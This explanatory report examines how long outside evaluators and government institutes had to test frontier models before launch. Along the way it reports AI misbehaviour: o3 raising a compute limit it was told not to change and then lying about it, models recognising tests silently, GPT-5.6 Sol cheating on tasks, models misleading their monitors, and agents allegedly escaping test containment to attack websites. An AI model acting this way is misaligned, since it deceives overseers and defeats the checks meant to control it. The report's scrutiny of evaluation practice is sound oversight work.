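METR was more positive about GPT-5 four months later. Its chief executive, Beth Barnes, told Transformer for its article *GPT-5 is no slowdown* that increased access and better evaluation methods had allowed "a more meaningful evaluation than with past models". METR had somewhat longer to test GPT-5 than o3, and it could also read the model's full reasoning and had background information from OpenAI. Barnes credited access and methods together, so it is hard to say how much the extra days contributed.

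### Apollo's decision on Claude Opus 4.6

Apollo Research usually tests for deception by putting a model in an invented situation where deceiving someone would help it reach a goal. In one test of o3, described in OpenAI's system card, Apollo gave the model 100 computing credits for a training job that needed more, and told it not to change the limit. The model raised the limit to 500. When a system administrator later asked about this, the model replied that it had stayed within the original limit.

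A result like this is informative because the model behaved badly despite instructions not to. A model that left the limit alone would be much harder to interpret, since it might be honest or might have behaved well because it recognised the test. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness, and it was the main obstacle with Claude Opus 4.6.

According to miclchen, Apollo received a first checkpoint of that model on Saturday 24 January 2026 and a second on Monday 26 January. Anthropic launched the model on 5 February, 12 days after Apollo first had access, but miclchen reports that Apollo has indicated its actual testing window was shorter. Apollo gave no formal assessment. Anthropic's stated reason in the system card was that developing the experiments Apollo needed would have taken "a significant amount of time".

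Anthropic (2026) investigated evaluation awareness in its own alignment assessment for the same system card. It found that Opus 4.6 did better than its predecessor on a measure of how often a model says it is being tested, but that the model could often distinguish tests from real use without saying so. This makes Apollo's problem harder, because testers commonly look for awareness by searching the model's written reasoning for remarks about being in a test. If the model can recognise a test without mentioning it, finding no such remarks is only weak evidence that it was unaware.

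Apollo would presumably have needed scenarios realistic enough for the model to mistake them for real work, or experiments that compared the model's behaviour when it did and didn't believe it was being tested. Either would have taken time to build and check. Running the existing tests for another week would have produced more results that were just as doubtful.

METR had seven days to test GPT-4.5's capabilities and could at least report what the model had managed to do, but a week of deception tests may yield no usable finding if the model recognises that it is being tested. The lack of an assessment is therefore neither a good nor a bad sign about Opus 4.6.

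Apollo had been short of time with Anthropic's models before. It was one of the evaluators that had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and according to miclchen, Anthropic acknowledged "fairly short notice" and a "very rapid turnaround."

### SecureBio's eight days with GPT-5.5

SecureBio had access to two pre-release checkpoints of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for eight days, from 2 to 9 April 2026, six of which were weekdays. During that time, OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block biological content.

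SecureBio got its firmest results from question-and-answer tests it had built earlier. On its Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about practical laboratory problems, the newer checkpoint scored 52.0%, higher than any other model SecureBio had tested and any human expert who had taken the test. An evaluator with tests like these ready can run them many times within a week.

SecureBio also asks models to carry out steps in a protein design process that has both legitimate and dangerous uses. The model refused so often that too few attempts remained to support firm conclusions. Turning off the filters had not removed the model's training to refuse. A version without that training would probably have helped this part of the evaluation more than extra days of testing.

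Three experts with doctorates also questioned the models by hand for about 22 hours in total, a little over seven hours each, within an eight-day window. They found that the model usually recognised dangerous requests and kept its answers general, but that some innocent-sounding framings weakened its refusals. SecureBio did not systematically test jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round safeguards. It said it was uncertain whether a highly motivated user could succeed, and finding out would have taken a separate effort.

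### Models with no stated length

METR's (2026) report on GPT-5.6 Sol, dated 26 June, describes the access in detail but not how long it lasted. METR had the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual restrictions on its answers. It could read the model's raw reasoning, and OpenAI gave it a guide to setting up the company's own scaffold, answers to a questionnaire and information about internal incidents. This access was much deeper than METR had for GPT-4.5, but GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often that METR could not produce a reliable time horizon. METR also worried that future models might learn to hide bad behaviour from monitoring. It wrote that a traditional pre-deployment evaluation cannot rule this out, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

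METR and the research group Epoch AI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview before its release. According to *METR*, a third-party summary of METR's part in the testing, METR gave the model an unpublished machine-learning problem, and the model rediscovered four of the five key insights. Claude Opus 4.6 had found two. METR estimated that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to devise, build and test the same ideas. The summary doesn't give the length of METR's access.

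*Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists METR's published evaluations and their dates. The list includes Claude Opus 5.5, with a report dated 22 September 2026, but not GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or Google's Gemini models. Their absence doesn't establish that METR had no access to them, because Claude Mythos Preview is missing too and some of METR's work appears only in developers' system cards. The page also mentions two longer risk assessment exercises, from February to March and from August to October 2026.

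Google's technical report on Gemini 1.5 Pro, as quoted by miclchen, says that external groups had access to a February 2024 checkpoint for "a number of weeks". They could send prompts and read the answers but could not look inside the model (black-box access).

### The disclosed windows compared

The table lists these windows. A dash means that the sources named above don't give that detail. The o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini and Apollo rows come from miclchen's quotations of the original documents, so they are less reliable than the rest.

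| Model | Evaluator | First access | End of testing | Launch | Version tested | Length, and comments on the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | External groups | – | – | February 2024 | February 2024 checkpoint | "A number of weeks" |
| o1-mini | METR | 28 August 2024 | 9 September 2024 | 12 September 2024 | Pre-release version | 12 days; no confident upper limit on capability |
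| o1-preview | METR | 3 September 2024 | 9 September 2024 | 12 September 2024 | Pre-release version | 6 days; no confident upper limit on capability |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | METR | – | – | February 2025 | – | Most work in one week, possibly not before launch |
| GPT-4.5 | METR | About 20 February 2025 | – | 27 February 2025 | Earlier checkpoint | 7 days; "quick experiments" |
| o3 and o4-mini | METR | – | – | 16 April 2025 | Earlier checkpoints | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR); "relatively short" |
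| GPT-5 | METR | 10 July 2025 | 1 August 2025 (interim report) | 7 August 2025 | Pre-release version | 22 days; more meaningful than earlier evaluations |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Apollo | – | – | 29 September 2025 | – | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | METR | 4 November 2025 | 14 November 2025 (preliminary report) | 19 November 2025 | Early checkpoint, then final | 10 days to the report; "two weeks" overall |
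| Claude Opus 4.6 | Apollo | 24 January 2026 | – | 5 February 2026 | Two checkpoints | Under 12 days; too short for the experiments needed |
| GPT-5.5 | SecureBio | 2 April 2026 | 9 April 2026 | April 2026 | Two checkpoints | 8 days; no systematic jailbreak testing |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | METR | – | – | – | Final checkpoint and "railfree" version | – |

The table leaves out Microsoft's AI red team, which spent several weeks on GPT-5, because Microsoft is OpenAI's largest investor.

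Nine of the rows have a usable length, ranging from less than a week to 22 days, with a median of eight days. Using the longer figures for o3 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max leaves the median unchanged, but treating the two o1 models as a single evaluation raises it to nine or ten days. All nine periods, as counted here, are shorter than the European Code's 20 business days.

These numbers show no clear trend. METR's time with OpenAI's models rose from seven days for GPT-4.5 to 22 for GPT-5, then fell to ten for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The drop may not mean much because METR considered the later model a small step beyond GPT-5 and could reuse much of its earlier work. The only usable duration from 2026 is from SecureBio, which does a different kind of testing. The trend in the depth of METR's access is clearer. In February 2025 it had an earlier checkpoint and some internal results, and by June 2026 it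 had the final model, its raw reasoning and reports of internal incidents.

The sample is also narrow. METR carried out seven of the nine evaluations, and seven of the nine tested OpenAI models, so the median mostly describes one evaluator and one developer. Even OpenAI didn't consistently report how long evaluations lasted. Its system cards for GPT-4.5 and o3 describe five evaluations by private organisations: two by METR, two by Apollo and one by the security company Pattern Labs. OpenAI gave lengths only for METR's two.

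The missing windows could be longer or shorter than the published ones. Evaluators have a reason to mention time when they had too little of it, which would make short windows more common in the record. The median also leaves out Gemini's "a number of weeks", which is too vague to include but probably means more than eight days. But developers have little reason to publish a length that looks bad, which would keep some short windows out of the record.

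The median also leaves out models that no private evaluator saw before release. METR's list includes three reports on models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, which METR tested after release without the companies' involvement. Adding these to the nine windows as zero days each would lower the median to seven days.

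## Government institutes' access in Britain and the United States

In May 2023 Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street, and each agreed to let British officials test new models before release. A month later he announced that the companies would give "early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes". According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), a small team in Downing Street was still trying to work out what that access meant, because officials had negotiated the wording with the companies but not the technical details.

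The two sides then argued over the government's request for the models' weights, the numbers produced by training that anyone needs to run a model on their own computers. The companies regarded the weights as their most valuable property and refused. Officials dropped the request when it became clear that they could run the tests they wanted through a chat interface. As a compromise, the companies agreed not to log the tests or ask individual testers to identify themselves, since some researchers feared that a company able to watch the tests could adjust its model to pass them. Because officials do not have the weights, they can test a model only for as long as the company gives them access.

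Britain hosted a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) is the chair's statement from the summit. In it, world leaders and ten companies recognised the importance of working together to test the next generation of models, and acknowledged that testing should happen before and after deployment. The government also launched UK AISI, whose first task was to have an evaluation process ready for the models due in 2024. The statement sets no period of access and doesn't commit any company to hand over a particular model.

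UKTN (2023), a technology news site, reported that it was unclear whether the agreement was voluntary or binding. Labour, then in opposition, promised to legally require independent testing before release. Labour has governed since 2024, but UK AISI's access still depended on voluntary agreements in October 2026.

It is also unclear which companies had promised what. Sunak said that the AI companies at the summit, including Meta, had granted Britain "privileged access" to their technology. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* lists only Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic as having committed before the summit to pre-release access. Whether Meta later broke a promise therefore depends on which account is right.

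### The first missed launches

In spring 2024 Politico reported that most of these companies had not given UK AISI early access to their models. According to the AI Safety Newsletter's summary of the report, only Google DeepMind had shared models before deployment, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not. Anthropic had released Claude 3, then the most powerful language model available to the public, without giving UK AISI any time to test it first. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, said that pre-deployment testing was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement".

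TIME later confirmed part of this account. Three people with knowledge of the matter told the magazine that UK AISI had tested Google's Gemini Ultra before its launch, and two of them said the test had found no significant risks that weren't already known. Nobody had reported that test until January 2025, so a lack of reports about a model is weak evidence that the institute never had access to it.

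UK AISI was still hiring at the time, which may have limited what it could do with early access. The institute's chair recalled in its *Fourth progress report* that the responsible government department had one AI researcher when he arrived in June 2023. Nearly a year later the institute had more than 30 technical researchers.

Anthropic gave UK AISI early access to the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which it released in June 2024. An online post titled *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* quotes the model card, where Anthropic wrote that the institute had tested "a near-final model" and shared the results with its American counterpart. The writer inferred that the access was shallow, since Anthropic would probably have mentioned anything deeper, and warned that users with much more time might find dangerous abilities that such a test had missed. Anthropic may have left the details out because the document was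 short, but the two American and British reports published later that year contain much the same warning about time.

### The joint tests of late 2024

The United States set up its own AI Safety Institute (US AISI) at about the same time as Britain. In August 2024, US AISI signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to their models before deployment. The two institutes then jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic launched on 22 October, and OpenAI's o1, which came out on 5 December. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* confirms the first of these tests.

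The institutes published long technical reports on both models. In each, they described their time only as "a limited period of access", but they were more open about how they used it. According to US AISI and UK AISI (2024), staff testing Claude first ran trial versions of the tests on a practice set of tasks and read the results by hand, looking for faults that might have made the model seem weaker than it was. They corrected prompts and test environments, ran the full set, reviewed the results, fixing a few more bugs in the tasks as they did so, and wrote their report.

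o1 took more work. The institutes had an early version that made mistakes when it called tools or formatted its answers, so staff had to adapt the programs that connected it to the tests. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) recount that problems remained even after the first full run. Staff went back to the practice tasks, reduced the errors and ran everything again. A window long enough for one complete round of testing would have been too short for this model.

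The institutes tested Claude's abilities in biology, cyberattack, and software and AI development, as well as the strength of its safeguards. US AISI's biology results depended heavily on whether the model had tools. On LAB-Bench, a set of multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research, the model without tools scored well below human experts in every category except reading tables. With tools, it beat the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. If testing had ended before staff connected those tools, the institute would have reported weaker results. UK AISI chose not to publish its biology findings.

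The institutes tested o1 in the first three areas but did not test its safeguards. OpenAI had not yet added all the safeguards it planned for the public version, so testing them would have provided little information about the released product.

In cyberattack tests, o1 outperformed the older models at US AISI but not at UK AISI. US AISI gave it ten attempts at each of 40 public hacking challenges, and it solved 45% of them at least once, compared with 35% for the best older model. UK AISI used 47 challenges, 32 of them privately developed. Of the challenges it rated suitable for a technical non-expert, o1 solved 79% and the best older model 90%. At the next level of difficulty, both solved 46%. The institutes used different tasks and different programs to run them, and either could explain the gap. A company that gave only one institute access would have received a different answer about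 whether its model was an advance, depending on which institute it chose.

The institutes told readers not to treat the findings as an indication of whether either model was "safe or appropriate for release", and described the results as preliminary and partial. Because testing time was limited, they expected real users to find ways to get more out of the models and, in Claude's case, to get round its safeguards more thoroughly. They wrote that longer evaluations would support firmer conclusions, but they also asked for more resources, more varied agent designs and monitoring of the models in real use. They noted that they had spent far less on running the models than it would cost to pay a person for the same tasks, so a bigger budget might have raised the scores even in the same number of days.

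UK AISI had tested 16 models by January 2025, at least three of them before launch, according to TIME. The institute often did not publish its results or say whether companies had acted on them, citing security and intellectual property.

### The windows with known lengths

miclchen lists how long the institutes had with three of Anthropic's later models, mostly by quoting Anthropic's system cards. Both institutes had new names by then. The British one replaced "Safety" with "Security" in February 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The table also includes the two joint tests for comparison. A dash means that neither the institutes' account of their methods nor miclchen's list gives a start date.

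| Model | Institute | Start | Length given | Launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | UK AISI and US AISI | – | "A limited period of access" | 22 October 2024 |
| o1 | UK AISI and US AISI | – | "A limited period of access" | 5 December 2024 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK AISI | 22 September 2025 | Seven days from access to launch | 29 September 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | UK AISI | 13 November 2025 | Eight days of testing | 24 November 2025 |
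| Claude Opus 4.5 | CAISI | – | One week, with at least two or three days of red-teaming | 24 November 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | UK AISI | – | Three working days | 5 February 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | CAISI | – | One week | 5 February 2026 |

The British windows were five weekdays for Sonnet 4.5, six for Opus 4.5 and three for Opus 4.6, all less than a third of the 20 business days in the European Code. Three models from one developer are too few to show that British access was shrinking. The Sonnet 4.5 figure measures time until launch, so the testing may have been shorter. UK AISI also tested an early snapshot of Sonnet 4.5, which may have differed from the model Anthropic released a week later.

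The American and British figures for Opus 4.6 use different units, though the Americans appear to have had more time. CAISI's week probably contained five working days. If CAISI tested on only two or three of them, the minimum given for its week with Opus 4.5, the two institutes may have done about the same amount of work.

Developers also need time between the end of testing and release to act on what testers find. UK AISI started testing Opus 4.5 on a Thursday. Eight days of testing, counting the first, would have ended the following Thursday, and Anthropic launched the model on the Monday after that. Anthropic would have had one working day and a weekend to respond to anything the institute reported at the end, though the institute may have passed on serious problems as it found them.

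According to CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, UK AISI found more than a dozen vulnerabilities in GPT-5 that would have allowed users to develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed all of them before releasing the model in August 2025. This implies that testing ended, or at least produced its main findings, early enough for repairs. A few months earlier, the institute had no pre-deployment access to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to *60 U.K. Lawmakers Accuse Google of Breaking AI Safety Pledge*.

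### Washington's growing role in 2026

When Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access to the model for safety testing, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The institute published its findings six days after the announcement, but it may have started testing earlier, so the six days don't measure how long it tested the model. It also tested the hacking abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and on 5 May it announced a partnership with Microsoft to work on dangerous capabilities and safeguards.

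In the same month, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to its earlier ones with OpenAI and Anthropic. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that the new agreements allow testing in classified environments, and that developers supply versions with weaker safeguards. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, "some on unreleased models". That description gives neither the number of unreleased models nor the length of each evaluation.

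President Trump's executive order of 2 June provided for voluntary early access of up to 30 days. Later that month his administration went beyond testing and asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that a short list of trusted partners would get the model first, and that the government would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period". The request came out of conversations with the White House offices responsible for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy.

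A staggered release gives the government more influence over a launch but does not necessarily give its testers more time. CAISI could have used the preview period to continue testing GPT-5.6, but officials could approve customers without running any tests.

The US government also imposed temporary export restrictions on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, that June. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, the restrictions effectively banned foreign users from both models. To get them lifted, Anthropic tightened its safeguards and offered the government more of the early access that companies had given voluntarily since 2024.

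### The dispute over British access

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 for approved partners only, and UK AISI did not get to test it first. ITPro calls this the first time the institute had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. Reports about Claude 3 in 2024 suggest otherwise, but it was still a clear break with recent practice. British officials worried about a wider protectionist shift among American technology companies, while a Cabinet Office spokesperson pointed out that "only last week" the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release.

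That statement about GPT-6 Astra shows how little an outsider can learn from the phrase "tested before release". It would be true whether UK AISI had worked on the model for a month with its safeguards off or a small team had spent two days on an early checkpoint. The spokesperson may have meant that the testing took place the previous week, or only that the launch did.

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. A senior American official said the aim was to secure US systems before partners got the models, and that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Either American testers finished with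 GPT-6 Astra before the British began, or the policy was less consistent than the official claimed.

The request seems to explain why UK AISI missed Mythos 5.1, though Anthropic declined to comment. When it announced the model, the company had written that only a set of US organisations could use it and that it was working with the US government to extend access to more domestic and international partners. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) also connects the request to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies launched on 22 September. METR's report on Opus 5.5 is dated the same day, so a private American evaluator had apparently tested at least one of these models while the British government was waiting.

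The White House had asked for a delay, not a ban, but a delay could have the same effect. If a developer has already chosen its launch date, each day of American review shortens the British window by a day. With windows of three to six weekdays, a week's delay would leave UK AISI with no access before launch. To prevent this, developers would have to postpone their launches or give both governments access at the same time.

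The Trump administration reportedly reversed the request within three weeks, so developers could again share models with UK AISI before release without going against the administration's wishes. The Telegraph first reported the reversal on 11 October, and the Straits Times carried a Reuters summary, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

The next day Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said that the institute was "now conducting rigorous evaluations of the latest generation of models", including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express notes that the announcement did not name all the models. Narayan gave no start date for the tests, so he confirmed that the institute had access to Argon but not that it could test the model before release. He was also cautious about how long the arrangement would last, saying that a country reliant on someone else's technology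 has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

### Less published in Washington, more in London

On 8 November, the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) revealed that the American centre had stopped publishing its research. Members of Congress began asking in August why its reports on the safety of particular AI systems had stopped. The centre, recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), had no permanent director. The government had hired one in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The centre's budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's.

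Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had also been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared the administration might alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. With more money, the centre could test models for longer, but the public could not tell whether it had done so if it kept the results to itself.

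CAISSI has continued to work on testing methods, but this work does not replace its reports on individual models. On 24 November it asked for public comments on a draft guide, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), about measuring how much an AI system helps people do things they otherwise couldn't. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the term Trump prefers to AI.) Scale AI has also published DualChem, a test of 600 chemistry questions that it developed with the centre and has run on roughly 30 models, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

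The halt has little effect on what outsiders know about how long American tests last, because the two CAISI windows with known lengths come from Anthropic's system cards and the centre's own long reports of 2024 never gave a number of days. Those reports did record which version the staff had tested, what went wrong and what they had to run again. Readers need these details to judge whether a one-week window was enough.

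UK AISI still publishes some of its test results. On 1 December it reported results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network it had built to test whether models can carry out a cyberattack without human help. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the network took five months to design, build and secure. The institute's known testing windows have all been much shorter than that. GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra both took over the network the first time the institute used it.

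Running the models would take up much of a short testing window. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours per run for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. Three consecutive working days, from 9 a.m. on the first to 5 p.m. on the third, span 56 hours. Testers could start many runs in parallel on the first day, but with GPT-6 Astra they would not have time to read the results, fix a fault and run the test again. Such a fault occurred on Zero Energy, where a misconfigured router let the models reach protected parts of the network by an easier route than the institute had intended.

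## Accounts from staff and testers in the press and in court

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into one week that spring to meet a launch date its leaders had set. In a system card published the following month, OpenAI said outside testing of the model ran from early March to late June, close to four months. Both accounts can be true, because they cover different testers and different risks.

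### GPT-4o

The Post's article, which the Sun Journal republished, relies on three people familiar with the matter, who asked for anonymity because they feared retaliation. GPT-4o was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework. The tests looked for abilities that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or kill or severely harm many people. One of the sources said, "We basically failed at the process." According to the sources, some safety staff felt pressured to hurry, and OpenAI invited employees to a launch party before the testing had begun.

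A representative of OpenAI's preparedness team, also speaking anonymously, told the Post that the evaluations took place in a single week, which he thought was enough to complete them. But he called the timing "squeezed" and said the team was "rethinking our whole way of doing it". Lindsey Held, a spokesperson, said OpenAI "didn't cut corners on our safety process" and had committed to allowing more time in future. Because the company confirmed the length of these tests, that detail is better established than most of what anonymous sources report, but whether a week was enough is still disputed.

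The representative also described preparations not counted in the one week. A few weeks before launch, the team began rehearsing so that it could start "the moment we have the model". It booked human evaluators in several cities for hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the results and advises OpenAI's leaders, that there would be little time to analyse them. In April the representative had agreed with executives, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

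The fallback makes the early party invitations look less reckless, since OpenAI would have had something to launch whatever the tests showed. But it could only help if the tests found the danger, and the main worry about a hurried week of testing is that testers will miss something.

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes a much larger exercise. More than 100 outside red teamers, from 29 countries and speaking 45 languages, worked in four phases. In the first, ten people tested early checkpoints limited to single exchanges, and in the second, 30 tested versions with early safety measures. The last two phases had 65 people each, and in the fourth they used near-final versions through the iPhone app. The testers concentrated on the risks that speech adds. For example, the model occasionally imitated the user's voice during testing. OpenAI gives dates for the whole exercise but not for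 each phase, so it is unclear how far the red teamers had got by launch.

| Date in 2024 | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Early March | Outside red teamers get their first access | OpenAI |
| April | Preparedness team and executives agree on the fallback version | Sun Journal |
| A few weeks before launch | The team begins rehearsals | Sun Journal |
| One week before launch (exact dates unpublished) | The team tests for catastrophic risks | Sun Journal |
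| 13 May | OpenAI launches GPT-4o without some multimedia features | Sun Journal |
| Late June | The dated period of outside red-teaming ends | OpenAI |
| 8 August | OpenAI dates its system card; outside testing of developers' access to the model continues | OpenAI |

The six or so weeks of red-teaming after launch may still have been in time for some features. Held told the Post that OpenAI had held back some multimedia features "initially to continue our safety work", and the system card mentions a limited trial of the voice mode, so the June testers may well have been working on features that the public didn't have yet. But people could use the text and image features from May, and OpenAI wrote that most of its Preparedness evaluations focused on text and vision. For the product released on 13 May, the squeezed week therefore matters more than the four months.

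A week of testing may have been tolerable for GPT-4o, because OpenAI reported that it matched GPT-4 Turbo, an existing model, on English text and code, and the Post reported that staff expected it to pass. A week would have left much more uncertainty about a model that was far more capable than its predecessor.

The Post also quoted two former employees by name, but neither had described the week itself. William Saunders, a research engineer who resigned in February, before the GPT-4o tests, had spoken on a podcast about "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet shipping dates. Jan Leike, who had co-led a different team that worked on the dangers of far more advanced systems, resigned days after the launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Their comments make the anonymous account more believable but don't confirm its details. People who could confirm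 them had reasons to stay anonymous. In June, several current and former employees had signed an open letter asking AI companies to release workers from confidentiality agreements so that they could warn the public about risks.

### The Financial Times on o3

The Financial Times published *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025) on 11 April, five days before OpenAI released o3. The newspaper had spoken to eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing. According to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), a summary on Investing.com, they said that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups just days for evaluations and was putting fewer resources and less time into reducing risks. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that, according to the sources, OpenAI did this to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI.

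Other outlets reduced this to a before-and-after comparison. Chivers (2025), in *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*, wrote that OpenAI used to allow months and now gave days, and The Decoder compared GPT-4's six months with a few days for o3. But the six months covered a whole safety programme, while the days were the time particular testers had. The evidence would be much stronger if some of the eight had tested both models and were comparing their own experience.

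METR had access to o3 for 15 days or three weeks. If that period ended at launch, METR got the model between 26 March and 1 April, at least ten days before the Financial Times published its report. METR was therefore probably not one of the testers who reportedly had less than a week. OpenAI's other outside evaluators for o3, Apollo and Pattern Labs, might have been, but their dates are not public.

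METR's shorter testing periods for o1-preview and GPT-4.5 also make it less clear that testing time was cut recently. OpenAI's staff had tested GPT-4o for catastrophic risks in a week, almost a year before the report. If testers' time did fall from months to days, much of the drop had probably happened by 2024.

The Financial Times also reported two complaints that were less about the time allowed for testing. The first was that OpenAI ran safety tests on earlier versions of its models than the ones it released, as happened with METR's tests of o3. The second was that OpenAI had not run promised tests on specially trained versions of its newest models. In such a test, the developer trains a copy of the model on specialist material, such as virology, to see how dangerous it could become if someone were determined to misuse it.

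OpenAI answered that automation had made its testing more efficient, and so seems to concede that testing took less time. Its answer doesn't address the specially trained versions, because someone has to assemble the material and train a version before automated tests can measure it. A company in a hurry is likely to skip that step.

All eight accounts could be true without describing OpenAI's testing as a whole. A biologist who had a model for four days would not necessarily know how long the cybersecurity team had been working on it. People unhappy with a process are also more likely to call a reporter than those who found it adequate. On the other hand, a system card can give one start date and one end date for a hundred testers, and only the testers would know if some of them joined only for the last few days.

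### Warnings from staff in November 2026

On 24 November 2026 Axios reported, based on more than two dozen sources, that employees at both OpenAI and Anthropic were worried. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*, the sources described tests in which the models had become difficult and at times impossible to control. They said some models had hidden how they reached their answers, or had given misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them.

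Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* reports that the employees were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only and whether to train new ones at all. Some thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. The split suggests that Axios did not speak only to people who agreed with each other, although people with no concerns would have had less reason to talk.

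The 2025 report was about too little time for testing, while the complaint in 2026 was that staff did not know how to control what they had already found. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that researchers had not yet found reliable technical ways to control the models' behaviour during internal testing. Extra weeks would help with that only if researchers used them to develop better methods. If a model gives its monitors false explanations, another month of reading them might only make the testers more confident in a wrong conclusion.

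Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic rejected the report outright. OpenAI's spokesperson said in reply to Axios that launches might come more slowly because of safety rules the company had recently introduced. Anthropic said it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us", but also that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Business Today reported that Anthropic had delayed pre-training of a recent model to strengthen its security.

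These delays could lengthen the time between the start of work on a model and its launch without giving testers more time. Anthropic's delay came before pre-training, when there was no finished model to test. Slower releases would give a developer's own staff more time with a model, but outside evaluators would benefit only if the developer also gave them access earlier.

### California's lawsuit

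On 16 November, a week before the Axios report, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over the attack on Hugging Face in July and similar incidents. The introduction to his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* attributes the attack to a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". The state makes its allegations "on information and belief", a legal phrase for claims that a party thinks are true but has not yet proved. No court had ruled on them when IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* described the case.

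California's case against OpenAI is more about how the company contained and monitored its models during tests than how long it tested them. The state accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safety practices and of creating a public nuisance. Gulf News' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes an accusation of "known testing of a dangerous product without oversight". The state also quotes current and former OpenAI employees, who warned that rapid progress could lead to a loss of control "in the very near term". Their warning is about the pace of development and is not evidence that any particular test was too short.

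The state alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and that OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face got in touch days later. It also alleges that in the preceding weeks OpenAI had ignored or missed signs that its agents were already outside the test environment. IBTimes UK also mentions an allegation that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June. If these allegations are correct, extra weeks of testing would have put outsiders in more danger, because OpenAI could not contain its tests and was not watching them closely enough.

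The state also alleges that OpenAI told it of more than 80 occasions when the company lost control of its agents during testing. IBTimes UK notes that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. The figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many tests OpenAI ran and over what period. Eighty failures would be alarming in a few hundred tests but would suggest a rare fault in millions, though OpenAI would still have to contain it.

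California alleges that OpenAI announced a pause in training its most capable models on 25 September and ended it six days later, on 1 October, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the complaint. IT之家 reported an 11-day halt that also covered evaluation. The two accounts are compatible if the halt began with the incident on 20 September and OpenAI announced it five days later.

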